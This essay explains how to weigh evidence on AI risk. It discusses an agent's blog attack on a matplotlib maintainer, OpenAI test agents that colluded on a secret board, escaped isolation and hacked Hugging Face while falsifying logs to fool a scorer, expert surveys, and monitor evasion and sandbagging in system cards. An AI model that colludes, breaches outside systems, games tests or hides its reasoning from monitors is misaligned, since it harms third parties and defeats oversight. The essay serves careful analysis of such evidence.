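Only one case in the study scored 8, and none scored 9. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent's account then published a blog post that named him and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

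The agent had acted through an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the account didn't make clear who was behind it. But the proposal, the rejection and the blog post were public, so anyone could read them and check their order. The harm to Shambaugh's reputation didn't depend on who had written the post.

The public record couldn't show whose idea the attack was. The traces on the web would be the same whether the agent decided on it alone, its owner ordered it, or a person wrote the post and let the agent take the blame.

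Later the owner released the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before starting work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the prompt did not explicitly call for such behaviour, and they think misalignment is a better explanation than malicious prompting. The prompt makes it less likely that the owner had given the agent a standing order to attack critics. But the owner had the most to gain from blaming the agent, and the prompt wouldn't include any message the owner sent during the dispute. A complete log of the session, or the model provider's own copy of it, would be much better evidence.

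A careful version of the story is that an AI agent's account published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, and there is some evidence that nobody told it to. This version is still worrying, and it doesn't rely on the owner's word for the rest.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators had far better records of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents worked together through a secret message board and that 700 of them attacked the company. It cites new reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

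The three apparent sources depend on one report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR and Redwood produced as one team. The press account credits the 700 to that report, which also gives the count of 1,200. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, repeats both numbers in a summary under the same title, which adds no independent support.

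In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a given software weakness. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the open internet. But many of them left each other notes on an internal OpenAI service, reached the internet, and used leaked login details to get into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The break-in was not part of the test OpenAI designed, so it provides evidence about the agents' behavior that an ExploitGym score would not.

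OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report describes how the company connected it to its own agents four days later. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's internal service. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July. Both companies' records therefore linked the intrusion to the same agents, which is much stronger evidence of responsibility than anyone has for MJ Rathbun.

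The later investigations differed in what they could see.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | The company's own staff, with outside advisers | Three researchers, on OpenAI's premises for six days |
| Period covered | May to July 2026 | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Records | Its own security alerts and system records, and transcripts from tests and training | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, all supplied by OpenAI |
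| Main limit | It was investigating itself | OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information |
| Inferred motive | To find solutions and cheat the test | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside team to look only at 7 to 13 July. A footnote in the team's report gives a start date of 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Either way, the scope left out May, when OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages during training, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Only OpenAI's report covers those events, and the outside team did not check it.

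The two reports agree that an internal research model did most of the damage and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. They also agree that the agents turned to cheating when they couldn't solve their tasks. The agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions too, and both investigations concluded that they mostly wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigations had been independent, because the outside team relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on the team's findings.

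### How many of the agents took part

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 used the message board. Seven hundred of those 1,200, or 58%, attacked a company. The 58% covers only agents that used the board, so it doesn't show that most of OpenAI's agents will attack a company if they get the chance. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the attackers were 3.5% of the total, and if it launched 50,000, they were 1.4%.

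The larger denominator helps to estimate how often an agent in this set-up would end up in an attack, and the smaller one suggests how agents behave once they are in contact with others that are already misbehaving. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

OpenAI also compared the tasks that agents discussed on the board with the benchmark as a whole, which works a little like a control. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30–40%, but with either figure, impossible tasks seem to have been an important part of the cause.

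The tests also ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its coding product could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original level. This is a reason not to apply the 58% to ordinary customers. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own models, and the reduction depends on those safeguards being switched on.

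### What the agents were after

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's data sets for answers that would let them pass the test, and that they may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation, saying the agents were trying to find the solutions online instead of doing the work.

After reading the messages, METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had found a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have handed in their answers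 and received full marks.

This account better explains why the agents carried on after they had the answers. OpenAI's account fits some of what they took, including private files from a similar benchmark, though those files might also have contained clues about scoring. Hundreds of agents may also have had more than one reason. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's computers would be connected to the test. Both reports support the broader claim that the agents were trying to beat a test, and neither found that they set out to harm Hugging Face.

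The claim that the agents saw nothing wrong has held up less well. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Such reasoning can be misleading, but here it at least rules out the claim that the agents did not know they were breaking the rules.

The outside team had far too much text for three people to read, so it gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The team found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The team spot-checked what it could and admits that it may have missed errors, or even lies. Agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts,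 though only in small and obvious experiments as far as the team could tell.

Nobody outside OpenAI has examined how the models came to behave like this. OpenAI says that cheating became more common during the main model's training runs, partly because training sometimes rewarded it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such causes after an incident, and that METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

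### Ten runs in 122

Unlike most incidents, the unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking tests come from a known number of runs, so their rate can be calculated. At least one such action occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8% (95% Wilson interval about 5% to 14%).

That average doesn't describe any particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol took only two of the 19 actions and Mythos 5 took the rest, so Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in at least eight of the ten runs. If AISI divided its runs evenly, with about 17 for each model, Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in roughly half of its runs. Each of the five models with a clean record could still have a true rate of up to 18%.

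The 8% is a poor guide to ordinary use because the test involved a hacking task, live internet access and disabled filters. It is a better guide to hacking tests at other organisations, which often remove the same filters. METR also cites an AISI incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, so this part of the Hugging Face story may not be unique to OpenAI.

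Without a control, even a count of runs can't show whether the actions happened because the filters were off, the agents were online, or the tasks were too hard. To find out, AISI could repeat the same tasks, changing one condition at a time and starting with the filters, to see whether Mythos 5 still targeted outsiders.

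## What do trials with volunteers and surveys of experts show?

In a randomised trial, researchers divide volunteers into groups by chance, give one group the thing they want to test, and compare the results. Most incidents lack this kind of control. Surveys of experts also depend on a sample of people, but they measure opinions. In both cases, a reader needs to know who took part, what they did or answered, and how much the result might have changed with other people.

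### 153 novices in a laboratory

People who say that AI helps novices make biological weapons and people who say it doesn't could both cite the same experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest public trial of its kind.

The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. Of these volunteers, 77 were randomly assigned to have both AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

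Three of the tasks formed a core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together they model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the volunteers began, so they couldn't pick a more striking outcome afterwards.

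Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Because so few people finished, the researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. Under the same assumptions, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all with such a task. This estimate uses far more of the data than the main result does, but the researchers chose the method after they knew how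 few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

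### What a trial of this size could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. They calculate that, with the completion rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

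Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In the internet group they were 5/71, or 0.070. Doubling them gives 0.141, a completion rate of 12.3%, and tripling them gives a rate of 17.4%. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, a trial of this size would still have found no significant difference nearly two times in three. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices.

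The opposite claim goes well beyond what the trial tested. Nobody in it tried to make a weapon. The volunteers worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up, and they did the steps as separate tasks, some of them simplified. Even the more favourable estimate is that AI helped modestly. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a model's mistakes.

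The volunteers used models without the filters that block dangerous requests, so in some ways they had more help than an ordinary user would. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and someone with more practice might get more out of it. Within the trial, though, the heavier users did no better at growing cells.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design. A sceptical reader can rely more on the advance registration and blind judging than on that assurance.

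The models in this trial are now old. The volunteers began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours on METR's technical tasks, and a model that METR tested seven months later reached at least 16 hours. Those tasks aren't laboratory work, so nobody can calculate from them how much today's models would help a novice. But this increase is a good reason to look for a newer trial before quoting this one, especially in an argument about developers' thresholds for biological risk. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case.

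The trial supports the narrower claim that, in the summer of 2025, AI models did not measurably raise the share of novices who completed a virus-building exercise in a well-stocked laboratory. The models probably helped a little with individual steps, and the trial was too small to rule out that they doubled the completion rate.

### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance

Another common claim is that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of human extinction. It goes back to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial.

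One question asked how high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would affect humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, with 48% of respondents giving it at least 10% and a quarter giving it 0%.

AI Impacts also asked random subsets of the respondents more specific questions. In one, respondents estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness, and the median answer was 5%. In another, respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. Readers who went through the published data counted 149 answers to the first question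 and 162 to the second.

The claim could come from the 48%, or from the median of 10%, which means that at least half of those 162 people answered 10% or more. But the 48% refers to "extremely bad" outcomes, which need not be extinction, and the 10% comes from the question about control, which also covered a permanent loss of human power. The claim also omits the median for the more general question, which was 5%.

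Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that the median for loss of control may be higher either by chance, since different people answered the two questions, or because respondents found a specific story more believable than a general one.

The median is the middle answer, while the mean is the total divided by the number of answers, so a few very high answers can raise the mean. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. In the 2022 survey, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%.

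Journalists sometimes confuse the mean with the median. IFLScience gave 5% as the mean in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but that was the median. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Gizmodo wrote that the survey "says there's a 5% chance" of AI wiping out humanity, which presents researchers' opinions as a measurement of the danger.

### The later surveys

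AI Impacts has repeated the survey twice since 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, gives the main figures from the latest survey.

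| Survey carried out | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

Primary sources can contain mistakes too. For example, AI Impacts describes the latest survey on its website as the largest at the time, but lists the larger 2023 survey on the same page.

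The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and the median was 5%. In 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median was 10%. The questions differed, but the figures show that the median can be 5% or 10% with a difference of only three percentage points in the share of respondents who answer 10% or more.

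The claim about half of AI researchers therefore fits the latest survey better than the survey it came from. A careful version is that about half of the researchers who answered in December 2024 put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more. AI Impacts published their answers 21 months later.

Some 10% estimates come from individuals rather than surveys. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) opens with a summary in which "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade" at more than 10%. In the article itself, only one researcher, Evan Hubinger, gives that estimate, and it covers the next ten years, about six years longer than the period in the summary. The shorter period may come from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned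 of extinction by the end of the decade without giving a probability.

### Who answers, and what the question says

In the latest AI Impacts survey, nine out of ten researchers contacted did not reply. This would bias the result if those who replied held different views from those who didn't. For example, researchers who put the risk at 10% or more made up 51% of the sample, but if they were twice as likely to answer as the others, their true share would be 0.51/1.49, or about 34%. No one knows the true share, and a larger sample with the same imbalance would have the same bias.

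AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly discusses the 2023 survey, argues that such a bias is unlikely to be large. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered a question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to use the survey to raise an alarm.

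This makes it hard to argue that activists produced the 5%. It doesn't settle whether the higher median from the 2024 survey, which had a lower response rate, would pass the same check. The bias could also run in different directions for different groups: women and people who had studied in Asia were both less likely than average to respond, but women expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia were more worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

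The effect can be much larger when people choose to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50% to an adapted version of AI Impacts' question before a public event on the subject. People who attend an event on AI risk are hardly typical, though the wording, answer format and date also differed from those of AI Impacts' survey.

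Studies of experts can have a milder form of this problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a study of 272 experts who were invited, were nominated by colleagues or applied through a public form. Applicants had to show relevant experience, but the results still describe those 272 people better than they describe the field.

News outlets also report on small polls. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Sampling error alone gives that figure a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%, which doesn't account for any bias from who chose to reply.

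The wording of a survey question can affect the answers as much as the choice of respondents. In the 2024 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey aren't sure why it exists. Someone who quotes only one of these dates can make AI researchers seem to expect full automation fairly soon or only much later.

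Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation or job losses when asked an open question about their main concern.

### A condition that disappears

A survey's own publisher sometimes simplifies its result. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) for predictions about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 survey, which included a question on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the heading for that question, the institute reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

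The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked in which year this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The median answer was 2050, but the heading omits that condition.

Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 80% gives a rough idea of what they expect overall.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
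|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065, so the heading makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. The calculation is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, and there may be no expert who gave both answers.

The definition is also easily left out. To meet it, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecaster who expects AI to do most office work adequately by 2035 could still give 2050 as the date for meeting this definition.

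The panellists were also predicting what the panel would agree on, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. In an earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and it presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. This was a mistake, because someone can be sure that a fifth of the panel will choose that description without believing that it has a one-in-five chance of being true. The institute revised the report after readers pointed this out.

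### How good the experts' forecasts are

A well-run survey can establish what experts believe, but not whether their beliefs are accurate. Some of their beliefs about shorter-term matters can be compared with results.

Hong and colleagues asked subject experts and superforecasters to predict the outcome of the novice trial. The forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. They overestimated how well the novices would do, and probably also how much AI would help.

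The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. It forecast the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Because the errors run in different directions, a reader can't correct for them by assuming that experts always overestimate AI or always underestimate it.

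Human extinction has never happened, so nobody's record of predicting it can be checked, and the estimates vary widely. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust a consensus among experts, but that these figures show a field unable to agree on anything. That is a good objection to treating 10% as an established probability. But about three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, which is enough agreement to contradict anyone who says that AI researchers consider the danger negligible.

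AI Impacts makes a similar case for its surveys. It sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but says they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5%, which is good evidence against a bias towards activists, but including them also means that some of the "expert" estimates come from people who have barely considered the question. Knowing how to build an AI model may not help much in predicting what governments, companies and armies will do with it.

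The Forecasting Research Institute plans to question its panel for three years, so readers will be able to see whose shorter-term forecasts came true. If a forecaster predicts next year's test scores accurately, readers will have some reason to trust their forecasts for the year after, but much less reason to trust those for 2100.

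## How far can an outsider check a developer's own safety report?

A developer's safety report is harder for an outsider to check than a forecast of next year's test scores, because the same company usually sets the danger threshold, runs the tests and decides which details to publish. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reported that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

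Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its website summary of the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) concludes that Opus 5.5 "does not cross the threshold for novel weapons capabilities", meaning new chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help with known weapons to people who have only basic technical training, so shortening the conclusion to "Opus 5.5 can't help anyone make a bioweapon" would misstate it.

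### From the threshold to the release

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It sets one threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of changes to company documents, shows that Anthropic had reworded CB-2 by May 2026, a change the company calls a clarification. The old wording covered helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

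A model can stay below that threshold and still be dangerous. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 with automated tests and by asking experts to probe it. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, an earlier September release. The experts found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the right expertise missed. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts, but still released it with the company's broader set of biology safeguards, which also restrict some research that could be used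 for good or harm.

Much of the judgement depends on comparisons between models. Opus 5.5 resembled Mythos 5.1, which had made modest gains over Mythos 5, the subject of the unclear judgement in June. In October, Anthropic placed the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 below CB-2 partly because it was less able than Opus 5.5. Relying on a comparison is sensible for a weaker model and saves expensive expert time. But small gains add up, and five successive improvements of 5% would make a model 28% better. Nobody could then say whether it was still below the threshold without knowing how far below it the first model had been. The new expert tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are therefore the most important evidence in this series of comparisons.

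MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence for the earlier model, also notes this dependence on tests that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May. Automated scores alone would be a poor guide. On one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, the smaller Haiku 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 but struggled to use its predictions to design anything.

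| Link | What Anthropic has published | What outsiders have checked | What rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The definition and its rewording | Anyone can compare the two versions | That the line is in a sensible place |
| Tests | The kinds of test | MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Mythos 5.1 | That the testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Results | A comparison with Mythos 5.1 and the main weaknesses | Anthropic's summary cites no outside result on weapons | What the experts saw |
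| Judgement | The reason, that the model can't replace scarce experts | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the weapons chapter of an earlier report | That the weaknesses are serious enough |
| Decision | The safeguards it applied | Customers can see some of what the filters block | How well the filters withstand a determined attacker |

Anthropic's summary mentions outside testing by METR, but for a different claim, that Opus 5.5 can't automate AI research. Someone who skims the summary could easily think METR checked the weapons claim too. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the company's models as a group. That report covers events only up to 15 July, two months before the release of Opus 5.5, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

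### Finding the missing steps

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Each one states a claim, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. A good one also lists its defeaters, the objections that would make the argument fail if true.

Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5.5 might be written as a safety case for the claim that the model's abilities don't give a group a serious chance of making a novel weapon that the group couldn't have made without them.

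1. A group that wants to make such a weapon lacks some rare expertise.
2. The model could supply it only if it had good new ideas and sound scientific judgement.
3. Experts tested the model and found that it lacked both.
4. The experts saw the best the model could do.
5. Attackers with more time, better tools or several models at once couldn't get much more out of it.

Anthropic's summary covers only the first three of the five steps the conclusion needs. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a 2026 NPR report, raises a doubt about step 5 by quoting Alex Mallen of Redwood Research on how hard it is to learn anything from such tests about situations outside them.

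Step 4 would fail if the model had held back. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than researchers think, and could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In 36% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Opus 5.5's behaviour, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure for the later Mythos 5.2 was 43%, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether that model behaved better or worse as a result. These were audits of behaviour, so the 36% doesn't show that Opus 5.5 held back in biology tests, but it does show that the objection needs an answer.

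Step 3 has a less obvious weakness. Mistakes that only an expert would notice are a serious obstacle for a group without experts, but a well-resourced group may have capable biologists who would catch many of them. Such a group might lack only one speciality. The most useful evidence would come from testing how far scientists skilled in a neighbouring field get with the model. The 2025 laboratory trial doesn't provide this evidence, since it tested beginners on a known procedure.

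The developer could also argue that the safeguards would stop an attacker even if the model were able to help. If that argument is strong, an error about CB-2 matters much less. But it needs its own evidence, from people who have tried hard to get past the filters.

### Strong results and missing explanations

In AI Lab Watch's 2025 piece *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman criticised developers for not explaining why strong results on tests of dangerous abilities showed that their models were safe. He also wanted testers to draw out more of the models' abilities and companies to face some "hard accountability", though he recognised that both would cost more.

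A footnote in his post quotes one explanation that does make sense, within limits: a model without the skills tested in hacking exercises is unlikely to be of much help in a real attack. Failing the exercises is therefore reassuring, but passing them is only a minimum requirement for being dangerous. A model that passes may or may not be a threat, so the company needs some other reason to call it safe.

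As models improve, they pass more of these tests and the companies have to rely more on judgement. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, records that the model had reached the top of many of Anthropic's concrete tests, and that the company made judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risk remained low.

Stein-Perlman's criticism applies only partly to Opus 5.5, because Anthropic does give a reason for its conclusion about novel weapons. But its summary doesn't include a result that would have led to the opposite conclusion. It does include one for AI research. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85% on a test made from engineering problems that its staff had solved, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Outsiders can dispute the 85%, but they can also track how close scores get to it. On what appears to be the same test,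 thezvi reports 62.8% for "Model 2", a model Anthropic had not released, so a system card for a newly released model may not describe the company's most capable model.

Anthropic has since conceded part of the general point. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, lists the main recommendations. Developers should test long conversations as well as single questions, compare AI graders with human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and describe their set-up well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also count refusals of harmless requests, and remember that a flat refusal can fail someone in a crisis.

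These are good standards for judging any system card, including Anthropic's. But they don't address Stein-Perlman's criticism, because the post is about a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, while he was writing largely about tests of ability. A developer could follow every recommendation and still not explain why a high score on a biology test is no cause for alarm.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks much the same questions about safety tests as the Stanford guide does: what did the testers measure, and which claims does that support? For Opus 5.5, the measurements are test scores and experts' observations, but the claim is about what the model could do for a team that nobody has observed.

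### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released the same month as Opus 5.5, needs a different safety case. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI states that Astra has reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so the case for release depends on the model's good behaviour and on safeguards against misuse.

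Most of OpenAI's seven main points compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra is harder to trick into breaking its rules, more resistant to hidden instructions on web pages, and less likely to take destructive actions at work. An improvement on Sol doesn't show that Astra is safe enough. Astra is also better at hacking, so it could misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

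In one of the seven points, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring. The model has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could do badly on purpose without being caught, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

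This affects how to read OpenAI's finding that Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol in simulated coding tasks. If, to use invented numbers, each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would draw half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. This problem arises only if the system that raised the flags relied on the models' reasoning. OpenAI adds that its worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, readers should check whether a worrying finding in one part of the report weakens a reassuring one elsewhere.

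Anthropic's report on a later model is also a good place to look for unflattering numbers about an earlier one. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that monitors almost always caught the model carrying out a secret task when they could read its reasoning, as they do in practice. The result with the reasoning hidden is in the summary for Haiku 5.5, where it makes the newer model look good. On one test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49%.

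System cards can also change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. It also updated some of the alignment tests. Anyone quoting a figure from a card should note the date of the version they used.

### Reasons to look safe and reasons to look powerful

A developer has an interest in seeming safe, since a bad result can delay a release or attract regulators. It may also gain from seeming powerful, because investors pay for ability. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock-market listings. People often give extra credit to an admission that seems to go against the speaker's interest. That is a good reason to trust OpenAI's paragraph on monitoring, which is hard to read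 as advertising, but a poor reason to trust the statement that Astra has reached the Critical level, which warns of danger while also advertising the model's power.

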